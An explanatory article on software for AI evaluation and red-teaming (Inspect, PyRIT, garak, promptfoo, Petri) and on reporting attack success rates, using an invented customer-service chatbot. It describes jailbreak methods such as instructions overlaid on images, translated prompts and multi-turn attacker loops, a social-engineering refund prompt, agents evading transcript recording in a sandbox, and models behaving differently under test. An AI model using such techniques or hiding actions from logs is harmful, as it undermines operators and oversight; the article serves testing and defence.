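# Tooling and reporting frameworks for AI red-teaming and evaluation results

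## From a test run to a report

To evaluate an AI system, a tester sends it a planned set of inputs, scores the outputs and adds up the scores. Red-teaming, a practice that came from computer security, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, by hand or with software. Two kinds of program automate much of this work. An evaluation harness runs test sets against models, scores the answers and writes logs. A red-teaming framework generates and sends hostile inputs, scores the replies and stores them.

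Either kind can produce thousands of scored replies in a single run. The software does only part of the work of turning them into a report, and a person has to do the rest so that someone else can use it to decide whether to release the system, buy it or restrict its use.

### Fixed test sets and red-teaming

An evaluation with a fixed test set (usually called a benchmark if it is public) gives every system the same inputs and scoring rule. This is useful for comparisons, such as whether a new version does better than the last one. But a fixed set covers only the kinds of harm its writers had already thought of, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work on Microsoft's AI red team. In one of their cases, a model that accepts both images and text usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often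 complied when the team overlaid the instructions on an image. A tester using only a fixed list of typed prompts would have missed this weakness.

Red-teamers find such things because they can change their approach as they go. They often produce what Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, an example which shows that the failure can happen. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a single prompt has drawn a harmful reply, the team may not know why it worked or how likely it is to work again, and people may disagree on how bad the reply is. The attacks also depend on what the testers thought of trying, and *MonitrLLM* (2026) stresses that they may not show how the system fails in routine use.

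The rarer a harm is, the weaker the evidence from a test that finds no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's research lab, calculates how much weaker, treating the prompts as roughly independent trials. If a system fails on one prompt in a hundred, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below five percent. If it fails on one in a thousand, even 520 clean prompts barely distinguish it from a system with half that failure rate, because the worse system is 0.77 times as likely as the better one to give a clean result, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. Clean results are also little evidence about whether a system can produce a rare harmful reply at all, whereas a harmful reply that testers can reproduce is evidence that it can.

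In a pilot, the US standards institute NIST (2025) tested the same applications with fixed prompts, red-teaming and field testing, in which people use an application as they would in real life. It scored each application from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more risk. An assistant meant to discuss television series without spoilers got 2.29 from the fixed prompts, 3.55 from red-teaming and 4.29 from field testing. A meal planner got 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 on the same tests. The exact values deserve little weight because the fixed tests had only three prompts for television and eight for meals. Still, a reader with only the fixed-prompt scores would have underestimated the television assistant's risk and perhaps overestimated the meal planner's.

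The two methods also overlap. A team may collect red-teaming attacks that worked and run them against every new version as a fixed test set. The usual summary of the results is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that the scorer counts as successful. Usage of the term "red-teaming" has never been consistent. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found significant open questions about what the term covered.

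### An invented example

The following case and its figures are invented. A shop wants to release a new version of its customer-service assistant, a chatbot that runs on a language model bought from another company and can look up orders and grant refunds. The shop's test team has 200 attack prompts. It sends each prompt to each version 5 times, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time, and so collects 1,000 replies per version. An attack succeeds if the assistant promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids or gives out another customer's details.

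- Build A: 60 successful attacks in 1,000 replies, spread over 30 prompts with 2 each.
- Build B: 40 successful attacks in 1,000 replies, on 20 of the same 30 prompts.

### One test item, from input to decision

In one of the 200 prompts, a customer asks when a parcel will arrive and adds that the store manager has already approved a full refund, so the assistant need only confirm it. The prompt is meant to represent a risk that the shop cares about, but a prompt may represent its intended risk poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts on political topics from a published study that reported attack success rates above 80 percent in that category. Only one asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline, and a model could answer the other two without breaking any rule.

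The message goes to the target, which is the model or application under test, including its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools and filters. If a model uses tools in a loop, the target also includes the scaffold, which is the surrounding code that makes this possible. At this step a team can lose track of exactly what it tested. A result for the bare model may not hold for the shop's assistant with its filters on. The same model may also have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

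The assistant's reply is only one of many it might have given. Replies vary even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness. A team that sends the prompt once and gets a refusal doesn't learn how else the assistant might have replied. Testers can also miss abilities that a model has if their elicitation is weak. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, retries or training.

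A scorer turns the reply into a score. It can be a rule, a program or a person; a scorer that is itself a language model is called a judge. Suppose the assistant writes that it can see the manager's approval and will pass the request to a colleague. The scoring rule determines whether this counts as a successful attack, though its author may not have considered this case, and every later number depends on that decision. People also disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. When NIST asked annotators whether its applications had broken their guardrails, the first labels were 185 yes, 445 no and 111 "unable to determine", and another 223 cases had no answer. After calibration there were 49 yes and 218 no. The two sets differ in size, but the share of yes among the yes-or-no answers fell from 29 to 18 percent.

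The software stores the configuration, the transcripts, the scores and any errors in a log. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or task attempt. If the shop's team keeps only the total of 60 in 1,000, nobody can later find out that the successes came from 30 prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to re-examine other people's results, but the existing logs were not detailed enough, so they ran their own experiments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to keep every input and output, the judge's own log, the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all the settings.

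Next, someone combines the scores into a summary number, and the counting method can affect that number more than the replies do. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which a new attack method succeeded on 89 percent of prompts and an older one on 31 percent. For the new method, the original researchers drew 392 replies per prompt, picked the most promising one, and counted a success if it was harmful. The older method got a single reply per prompt. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392, so the two percentages measure different things.

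The writer of the report then chooses which numbers, conditions and examples to include. Conditions are left out most often. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5 percent of the groups, at least one setting needed to re-run the test was missing. The limit on reply length was missing most often, followed closely by the temperature. A report can also leave out the failures themselves if it gives only rates. A finding is one documented failure of the target, with evidence, conditions and severity. Severity is how much harm the failure could do in the intended use, not how often it occurs.

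The shop's release manager makes the decision at the end of the chain, but the test may not have covered what the manager is most worried about. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) starts from the problem that people who must justify a deployment often lack evidence of what happens in real use, because most testing aims at model capabilities. The shop's 200 prompts all come from pretend attackers. The manager may be more worried about honest customers who get a wrong answer on the return deadline, and the run contains nothing on them.

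### Who reads the report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. A report on the shop's assistant has six kinds of reader worth distinguishing.

| Reader | Question |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Which prompts got through, and can I make it happen again? |
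| Release manager | Can this build go out, and is it better than the one before? |
| Executive | What could a failure cost us, and who accepts the risk that remains? |
| Auditor | Can I trace each claim back to stored replies? |
| Regulator | Did the company do the testing that the law requires, on the product that it sells? |
| Outside researcher | Could I repeat this test, or compare it with results for other systems? |

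A report that satisfies one reader can be useless to another. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy people. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could re-run a result. All the policy people brought up who had reported it, the developer (first-party) or an independent body (third-party). They also wanted clear takeaways, since they have little time to piece together the technical details. The team therefore showed the same record in two ways, listing the missing settings by name for researchers and giving everyone else a plain-language caution.

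Engineers and the people who decide on deployment also judge success differently. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), engineers look to customer needs and technical requirements, while a deployment decision calls for evidence of how people actually use the system. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) describes a further difficulty for regulators, who can hardly compare developers when each reports in its own format. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. That duty would fall on the maker of a large model and hardly on the shop, but the shop's engineers may well want to read the maker's model report (also called a system card or model card), the public document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

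### Why "6%" cannot decide a release

If the release manager is told only that build A has a 6% attack success rate, they won't know how severe the successful attacks were. The rate would be the same whether all 60 successes were promises of a small refund or all were leaks of customers' home addresses. It would also be the same whether a few prompts worked every time or many worked occasionally, and those two problems might need different repairs.

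The 6% is the share of the team's chosen attacks that succeeded, but the manager may also mistake it for the chance that a customer gets a bad reply. The team could lower the figure by adding weak attacks to the list, without changing the assistant. More generally, Kaur writes that a measured harm rate depends jointly on the model, how testers try to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, so changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

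Some of the 6% may come from the scorer. A judge that wrongly flags 6 harmless replies in 100 would report 6% for an assistant that never fails. Using the same judge on both builds doesn't make the comparison reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right on 80% of replies from each of two systems, both of which truly fail half the time. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, the measured rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other. So the lower count for build B could reflect a safer assistant, or only a style of reply that the judge scores differently. The manager can't tell which without knowing how the judge performed on each build.

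Even an accurate 6% needs something to compare it with, such as the version customers use now or a limit the shop set before the run. If the shop set no limit, the manager has to make one up after seeing the result, when the launch date is already set.

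## What evaluation harnesses provide

During a run, a harness records much of the information that the shop's release manager lacks when given only "6%". It also handles parallel requests, retries and errors, so the team doesn't have to write its own code for them.

Inspect AI is an open-source Python harness from a British government body. Research groups built two other well-known harnesses, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, to compare models on standard benchmarks. These two harnesses differ from Inspect in what they store and how they average scores.

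### Dataset, solver and scorer

An Inspect evaluation has three main parts, according to the front page of its documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*.

- The dataset is usually a table with two columns. The input column holds the prompts. The target column holds either the correct answers or guidance for grading.
- The solver takes an input and produces an output. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. Others rewrite the prompt, hold a conversation over several turns or supply the scaffold for an agent, and a user can chain several together.
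- The scorer grades the output, by comparing text, by asking a judge or by running the user's own code.

The introductory example is the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether someone can work out what another person falsely believes. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The target answer is "pantry". Three solvers run in sequence to prompt the model to reason step by step, collect its answer and have it criticize that answer. A judge then compares the result with the target. The definition takes about a dozen lines of Python. To test another company's model, the user installs that company's package, supplies a key and changes one argument in the command. Removing the self-criticism step could change the score on the same questions, so a report has to describe the solvers as well as the dataset.

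For the shop, the 200 attack prompts are the inputs, and the target column can hold the rule on forbidden refunds and leaked customer details. The solver is harder to set up because the command names a model, but the shop needs to test its whole assistant. The team can rebuild the assistant inside a solver and test that copy, or write a solver that calls the real application. Inspect also has a bridge for agents from other frameworks, such as LangChain. In each case, the team has to check for itself that it tested the same assistant customers will use.

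### The sandbox

A model that can run code may damage the machine it runs on. Inspect can therefore confine the model's code to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is often a Docker container. Users can also write approval policies that determine which tool calls go ahead. Another solver lets a person attempt the same computing task as the model, so the team can collect a human baseline.

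A sandbox doesn't guarantee isolation, and Inspect's developers were still tightening theirs in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records that from 14 October, Docker sandboxes by default block any shared host folder that the agent could write to. On 28 October the developers changed how the harness reads files from a Docker sandbox, because a link controlled by the agent could redirect a read made with greater privileges to a protected file. The same release fixed a flaw that could let an agent's commands bypass transcript recording. Transcripts from earlier versions may therefore lack some of the agent's commands.

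### What one log contains

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, even if the run fails or somebody interrupts it. Suppose the shop's team sends its 200 prompts to build A with five repeats, which Inspect calls epochs. Going by the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log would contain:

- the status of the run: started, success, error or cancelled;
- the specification, with the task, the model and the time of creation;
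- the plan, with the solvers and the generation settings;
- 1,000 sample records, each with its input, target, output and score;
- the reductions, which combine the five scores for each prompt into one value;
- the results, meaning the summary numbers for the whole run;
- the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that the run used;
- the error message, if the run failed;
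- tags and notes, with a history of any later changes to them.

The log's status is worth checking first, because a log with only half the samples can still yield a plausible percentage. The log also records the reply-length limit and temperature if the team set them itself. Published results often omit these settings.

By default, Inspect logs the messages of every sample, but it logs the raw exchange with the model's host only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. An option saves the raw exchange for every call. For most of the large hosts, the log also includes the host's own identifiers for each request, so the team can later ask the host about a particular call.

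Inspect's logs can grow to several gigabytes. The default .eval format is binary, takes up about one eighth of the space of the equivalent JSON, and lets Inspect open a single sample without loading the rest. For people who work in other programming languages, one command prints any log as JSON and another prints the schema that describes its fields. A third command exports a run's configuration to a file that Inspect can use to repeat the run with the same settings, though the score may differ because replies vary and a company may have changed a hosted model in the meantime. Teams can keep the logs in a local folder or in online storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Hugging Face.

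If a run is interrupted, Inspect can retry it and reuse the samples it had already finished. It matches old samples to new ones by their identifiers and writes a new log next to the old one. If a team shuffles its prompts with its own code and gives them no fixed identifiers, Inspect can match the wrong samples without warning. It's safer to number the prompts before shuffling them.

### Reading the log

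The command `inspect view` opens the logs in a browser. A reader can click on a sample to see its messages, the scorer's explanation and any extra data in separate tabs. Another panel lists the dataset, the solver, the scorer and the revision of the test code.

The viewer is especially useful for catching scoring errors. A text-matching scorer has to extract the answer from the reply and then compare it with the target, and both steps can go wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. A reader can filter for samples marked incorrect and check the column of extracted answers. A blank there may mean that the model gave no answer, or that it gave the right one in an unexpected format. The column shows answers only if the scorer returns them along with the score. Inspect's built-in scorers do this, but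 a custom scorer has to be written to do it.

For build A, the shop's engineer can filter for the 60 successful attacks and read all of them. Sorting by sample puts the five replies to each prompt side by side, so the engineer can see what the assistant did differently in the two replies where the attack worked.

To share results, the team can bundle the viewer and the logs into a small website. The bundle includes a file that discourages search engines from indexing the site, but anyone who has the address can still open it. A company whose transcripts contain working attacks or customer details needs to put the site behind a login.

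### From the log to a table

Clicking through samples is a slow way to answer questions about a whole run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Dataframes* describes four functions that turn logs into tables for pandas, a common Python data analysis library. The tables have one row per log, sample, message or event, depending on the function. If each of the shop's two builds has one log, the log table has 2 rows and the sample table has 2,000.

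Each row of the sample table contains the prompt's identifier and the repeat number. Grouping the rows by prompt shows that build A's 60 successes came from 30 prompts, with 2 successes each. The identifiers also link the tables. In the documentation's example, a user loads two tables into a database and selects every sample that came from a Google model. By default, the sample table includes the scores but not the judge's explanations, which the user has to request as an extra group of columns. The companion package Inspect Viz draws charts, and another, Inspect Scout, searches transcripts.

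### Correcting a score

Reading the transcripts usually turns up scoring mistakes. Suppose the judge counted a reply as promising a refund when the assistant had only said it would pass the request to a colleague. The engineer writes a few lines of Python that load the log and call Inspect's `edit_score` function with the sample, the new score, the engineer's name and the reason. Inspect keeps the old score in a history, adds the change to the sample's record of events and recalculates the summary numbers. The engineer then has to save the log, because the function changes only the copy in memory. Build A's rate falls from 6.0% to 5.9%, and an auditor can see who changed the score and why.

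If the engineer reads only the successful attacks, corrections can only lower the success rate. The judge may also have missed some successes among the other 940 replies, so the team needs to read a sample of those too. The edit history is complete only if people use the function to make their changes. The UK AI Security Institute also documents a way to load a log, alter it freely and write it back without giving a name or reason. An auditor worried about tampering needs a copy of the original log stored where the test team can't overwrite it.

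An Inspect log can name code to run. Retrying or rescoring a log runs that code, so a team should do either only with logs from people it trusts. Since the release of 28 October, editing a log or recalculating its numbers no longer runs the code.

### lm-evaluation-harness and HELM

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which runs large collections of benchmarks on a model. Like Inspect, it can have a model write an answer, but EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* also lists request types based on log-likelihood, a measure of the probability the model assigns to a given text. For a multiple-choice question, the harness can compare the probabilities of the options without the model writing anything. This suits models that run on the team's own machines, because a hosted service that returns only text can't supply the probabilities.

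On the command line, the harness saves individual replies only if the user adds the option `--log_samples` and names an output folder, as EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* explains. Without that option, the user gets a table of scores but no replies to check them against. The Python interface saves replies by default.

According to EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, the harness scores the replies, reduces repeated replies to one value per question, and then aggregates over the questions. By default, it keeps only the first reply to each question, so the user has to ask for the average over all replies. Each of the 30 prompts that broke build A worked in 2 out of 5 replies, so counting only first replies could put the attack success rate anywhere from 0% to 15%, depending on the order of the replies.

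The overall score on a benchmark with several parts depends on how much each part counts. The harness can combine parts only by taking a mean, and it weights each part by its number of questions unless the user turns this off, as EleutherAI's *Groups & Benchmarks* describes. If a model gets 90% on a part with 200 questions and 50% on a part with 50, the weighted mean is 82% and the mean with equal weights is 70%. Both are legitimate, but a report that gives one of them has to name the method.

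HELM comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which used it to run public leaderboards. CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* emphasizes measures beyond accuracy, such as bias, toxicity and efficiency. According to CRFM's *Tutorial*, each run writes five JSON files, which contain the run's specification, the test items, every request and response, the statistics for each item, and the totals. A second command combines several runs into tables, in JSON and in LaTeX, a typesetting format common in research papers. A third opens a website for searching the replies. The public files for most HELM projects come to a few hundred gigabytes each, and those for the Classic leaderboard to more than a terabyte, according to CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results*.

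### The three projects in late 2026

Inspect's developers published eleven releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, ending with version 0.3.287, and since the middle of that month it has required Python 3.11 or later. Some of these releases can change scores. One fixed two text scorers that gave full marks when their cleanup of the target text left it empty. Another changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and the UK AI Security Institute warned that this might shift baselines. If the shop tested build A in September and build B at the end of October, part of the difference in scores could come from the harness. The team should use the same version of Inspect for both builds and name it in the report.

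The latest release of lm-evaluation-harness is version 0.4.12, from 11 May 2026. Its release notes (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*) list new ways to connect to models and many corrections. Before these fixes, the code for RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, dropped the body of the question from the prompt, the code for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, damaged answers that contained brackets, and the median function returned an arbitrary value from the list. Errors like these can remain in published scores for a long time because they are hard to notice without reading the prompts.

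HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026. Volunteers fix significant bugs when they have time, but they won't add features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards. The Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that tests may break as outside companies change or withdraw their models, and it directs users who need active support to other frameworks. The last version dates from 30 April (Stanford CRFM, *crfm-helm 0.5.16*, 2026).

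### Choosing a harness

| | Inspect AI | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | A team's own tests, conversations, agents with tools | Standard benchmarks, mostly single questions | Existing leaderboards and published results |
| Models | Hosted services and local models | Local models, including scoring by probability; hosted services | Hosted services and some local models |
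| Individual replies | Saved by default | Saved on request from the command line | Saved by default |
| Export | JSON, pandas tables, run configuration | JSON, upload to Hugging Face or Weights & Biases (an experiment tracker) | JSON, LaTeX tables |
| Latest release | 31 October 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 30 April 2026 |

Inspect is the obvious choice for the shop, because the assistant uses tools and the engineer needs to read the replies. A team that trains its own models and wants to know whether the latest one has got worse at standard benchmarks will probably find out faster with lm-evaluation-harness, provided the team turns on the option to save replies. HELM is hard to recommend for a new project, but it remains useful for examining the results that Stanford has already published.

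A team can use more than one harness. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Output* describes a wrapper that produces the same set of files, including an HTML report, whichever harness it runs. MLflow, an experiment-tracking project, describes an add-on for Inspect that compares two builds by matching the samples in their logs and testing whether the difference is statistically significant.

An automatic HTML report can include only the information the software has, so it may look finished but lack the shop's threat model, which is an account of who might attack the assistant, with what access and for what purpose. Since October 2026, an Inspect task can include a description of what the agent is asked to do, and a team can add its own notes to the log, but a person has to write them.

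| Part of the report | What the harness supplies by default | What the team must add |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | Settings, scores and usually the replies | A check that the scores are right and that the target matches the product |
| Purpose of the test | The name of the task | The decision that the test is meant to inform |
| Threat model | Nothing | Who might attack, with what access, and what they want |
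| Human baseline | In Inspect, a solver through which a person can do a computing task | People with suitable skills, the same instructions and time limits, and the comparison |
| Interpretation | Averages and often a standard error | What the rate means for real customers, and how it compares with the current version |
| Severity | Nothing, unless the scorer grades harm | A judgment of how much harm each kind of failure could do |
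| Decision | Nothing | A limit set before the run, and a named person who accepts the remaining risk |

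## What automated red-teaming frameworks provide

The shop's 200 attack prompts all came from its own test team, but a red-teaming framework can supply others. Some frameworks send a stored collection of known attacks, and some have a language model write new ones for the target and revise them after each refusal.

### The common parts

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four of these tools and found that they shared one basic design. The names differ from tool to tool, but a full framework has six parts:

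- The target connector sends messages to the system under test and collects the replies. It may call a bare model or operate the finished application through its web page.
- The attack generator supplies the attempts. It either draws on a stored list or gives an objective to a second language model, the attacker, which writes the prompts.
- The prompt converter changes the form of a prompt and keeps its aim, for example by translating it. A model that refuses a request in English may accept it in another language.
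- The multi-turn controller keeps a conversation going. It passes each reply back to the attacker, asks for the next message, and stops when an attack succeeds or the conversation reaches a limit.
- The scorer grades the replies, as in an evaluation harness.
- The store keeps the conversations and the scores.

Suppose the shop sets the objective of getting its assistant to promise a refund that its policy forbids, with a limit of ten turns. The attacker writes an opening message and the assistant refuses. The scorer marks this as a failed attempt, and the controller sends the refusal back to the attacker, which writes a second message. If the seventh message works, the framework records one successful attack. The success rate from such a run is the share of objectives the attacker reached within ten turns. Build A's 6% was a share of single replies, so the two rates aren't comparable.

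The result of a run like this depends on the attacker model, the target and the judge. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) points out that many established models refuse to write attack prompts. Those that agree vary in quality, and a weak attacker makes the target look safe. The report therefore has to name all three models.

Brokman and colleagues sorted the roughly 35 attack types in their four tools into five families:

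- attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, usually called jailbreaks;
- prompts that an optimizer computes from a model's internals;
- prompts that lead a model into biased text and similar failures;
- requests for malicious or insecure code;
- conversations that work towards a goal over several turns.

Nearly three quarters of the roughly 5,500 prompts were code requests or prompts for biased text, though neither is a major concern for an assistant that looks up parcels. Only 20 prompts started a multi-turn conversation.

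### PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is Microsoft's open-source framework for security specialists who want to assemble their own attacks. Its package page, *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, lists 1.1.0 as the current version, after 1.0.0 and 1.0.1.

A run usually starts from a scenario, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* defines as a reusable package of attack strategies, datasets and scoring. The user names a scenario and a target in the `pyrit_scan` command. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan*, which dates from before version 1.0, lists options for setting the strategies, the number of simultaneous attacks and the number of retries after an error, and for attaching labels. The shop should label every run with the build it tested, because the results for the two builds may otherwise be hard to separate.

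PyRIT keeps all conversations, scores and attack results in a SQLite or Azure SQL database, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*. People who prefer to attack by hand can use a graphical interface called CoPyRIT. For reporting, Microsoft's *pyrit output* describes functions that print results to the screen or a file, as console text or Markdown. An engineer can work from this output, but someone will have to write a separate version for the release manager.

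Each attack ends in one of four outcomes: success, failure, undetermined or error. An error such as a time-out means the attack never finished, so the team shouldn't count it as a refusal. If 100 of 1,000 attacks hit a rate limit and 54 of the other 900 succeed, the success rate is 6.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 5.4% and make the assistant look slightly safer than it is.

PyRIT doesn't record severity. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws, can import PyRIT's results and assigns each imported attack a severity based on its outcome. It rates every successful attack "High", however little harm the attack could do, and every attack with an undetermined outcome "Low". DefectDojo also leaves out refusals, so the imported records alone aren't enough to calculate a success rate.

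Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* describes a kind of run that makes fewer attacks. An ordinary scenario tries every selected technique on every objective, while an adaptive scenario moves on to the next objective after the first success. It starts with techniques it hasn't used yet, then mostly picks the one with the highest success rate so far, but with a set probability, called epsilon, it picks one at random. For 20 objectives and 10 techniques, an ordinary run makes 200 attacks, while an adaptive run with a limit of three attempts per objective makes at most 60.

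An adaptive run gives few further tries to a technique that fails early, and its choice of technique for one objective depends on what happened with the objectives before it. It is a good way to find out quickly whether build B has a weakness, but to compare builds A and B, the team needs an ordinary scenario that sends both the same attacks.

### garak

NVIDIA's garak is closer to a ready-made scanner. It calls its attack generators "probes" and its scorers "detectors". The user selects the target and the probes on the command line, and a setting fixes how many replies garak collects for each prompt. By default it writes three files, according to garak's *Reporting*:

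- a report file in JSONL format, which has one JSON record per line, with the progress and outcomes of the whole scan;
- a hit log, also in JSONL, with only the attempts that a detector scored as successful;
- an HTML report that summarizes the scores.

The JSONL report is the file to keep. Every attempt has a status: 0 if garak hasn't sent the prompt, 1 if the target has replied but no detector has scored the reply, and 2 if scoring is complete. An auditor can therefore see whether a scan stopped before finishing. When a probe and detector have finished, garak adds a record with the counts used to calculate their score.

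Two of these counts are easy to misread. Garak excludes replies that a detector couldn't score from the total, so in a scan that groups attacks by the attacker's intent, an intent with no usable replies appears as 0 out of 0. That could happen if a filter in front of the shop's assistant returned an empty message every time, and it isn't evidence that the assistant itself would have refused. The totals in the table of intents also count evaluations, not replies, so if two detectors score the same 100 replies, the table shows 200.

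The HTML report goes from broad categories down to probes and then to the detectors for each probe. It reports and grades results both in absolute terms and relative to other recently tested models. The underlying records can include confidence intervals and hit@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds). The hit log helps engineers start on repairs, but it omits failed attacks, so it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. Because the log collects every successful attack in one place, the organization should restrict access to it.

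The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has an open format for recording AI failures. An older edition of garak's *Reporting* gives a command that converts a finished JSONL report into this format. In its example, the command takes the report from a GPT-3.5 Turbo scan and produces a second JSONL file with "avid" in the name. The current edition doesn't mention the command, so a team that relies on the export should test it on its installed version.

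### promptfoo

Users configure promptfoo in a YAML file, a plain-text format. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe it as a tool with automatic grading and plugins that generate attacks. They work for a competitor, Dreadnode, but their description fits the developer's own. In a comparison with PyRIT, Promptfoo presents its product as a tool for engineers building applications, with attacks written for each application and a connection to pipelines that automatically test each new version of a program. It describes PyRIT as a set of building blocks for researchers.

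The shop could keep the YAML file next to the assistant's code and run a scan on every build. Reviewers could then see when someone had changed the test. But if the tool writes new attacks for each build, the team should save the attacks used on build A and run them on build B as well.

Promptfoo's Enterprise version also lets users manage findings. They can mark a finding as fixed, ignored or a false positive, comment on it, and change its severity to match their company's risk assessment. Findings come with advice on how to fix them, and Promptfoo documents exports to CSV and to SARIF, a format that many code-security tools can read.

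### Hosted services and red-teaming agents

A team without a security specialist may prefer a hosted service. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (April 2025) announced one as a public preview, built on PyRIT. The user connects a model or application and chooses easy, moderate or difficult attacks. A model that Microsoft fine-tuned for the purpose writes the prompts, and Microsoft's evaluators score the replies. The service produces a scorecard of attack success rates by risk category and by difficulty, and the user can open each attack and its reply. Microsoft charges for the evaluations.

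Microsoft suggests using the scorecard to help decide whether a system is ready for deployment. In the preview, however, the automated scans covered content-safety risks rather than breaches of the shop's own policy, such as forbidden refunds, so the shop's release manager would learn very little about refunds from a good scorecard.

Dreadnode's agent automates more of the work. The operator types a goal in plain English, and a language model chooses from more than 45 attack strategies, 450 prompt converters and 130 scorers. It then writes a Python script, runs it and uploads the results. The platform assigns each finding a severity and tags it with categories from standards such as the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications. Dreadnode offers the reports as PDF, Word or CSV files.

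Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their agent cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. Their evidence is a single case study on Meta's Llama Scout, in which the agent pursued 68 goals with three types of attack and finished 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The operator wrote no code. But nobody timed a specialist doing the same job with PyRIT or another library, so the paper has no measurement to support the "weeks" figure. They acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choice of strategies with an expert's. They also say that a comprehensive assessment takes days, based on internal work at their employer, Dreadnode. All three have a commercial interest in the claim, because customers need access to Dreadnode's platform to use the agent.

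The headline attack success rate of 85%, or 573 findings from 674 attacks, looks too high given the other reported figures. The same results table counts 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals, so 421 attacks (62%) succeeded at least partially. The remaining 152 findings match the number rated low severity, so the 85% appears to include 152 refusals.

Another reason for caution is that the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. In this kind of search, the attacker keeps revising a prompt until the judge gives a high score, so it can end up with replies that the judge overrates. A person needs to read a sample of them. Dreadnode's platform lets operators reclassify a finding and then recalculates the totals.

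A red-teaming agent reads the target's replies and may run code, so a hostile target could put instructions in a reply that make the agent attack the team's own systems.

### Auditing behavior with Petri

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, looks for any worrying behavior in a situation that a researcher describes in a few sentences. A language model called the auditor plays the user, makes up the tools and their results, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception or flattery. Petri runs on Inspect, so each audit produces an Inspect log.

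The shop could describe an honest customer who is upset about a late parcel and see whether the assistant invents a delivery date to calm them down. None of the 200 attack prompts would reveal that. But like the 6%, an average score doesn't measure how often real customers would get such a reply. The assistant might also behave differently if something in the made-up tools showed that it was being tested.

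### Four scanners on the same models

In their 2024 comparison, Brokman and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu Research, ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models. Each tool used its own attacks and its own scorers. The team also labeled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the scorers. These are the success rates that the tools reported for jailbreaks on three of the models:

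| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 59% | 55% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 47% | 49% |

The rate for GPT-4o ranges from 8% to 55%, depending on the tool. The ranking of the models also depends on the tool. Mistral Small looks much easier to break than Command R when tested with PyRIT, but harder to break with any of the other three tools. A report therefore has to name the tool along with the rate.

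Some of the spread comes from the attacks and some from the scorers. Garak's scorers had error rates as high as 37 percent in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's judges were the most reliable overall. One text-matching scorer treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, even when the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon that the scorer required.

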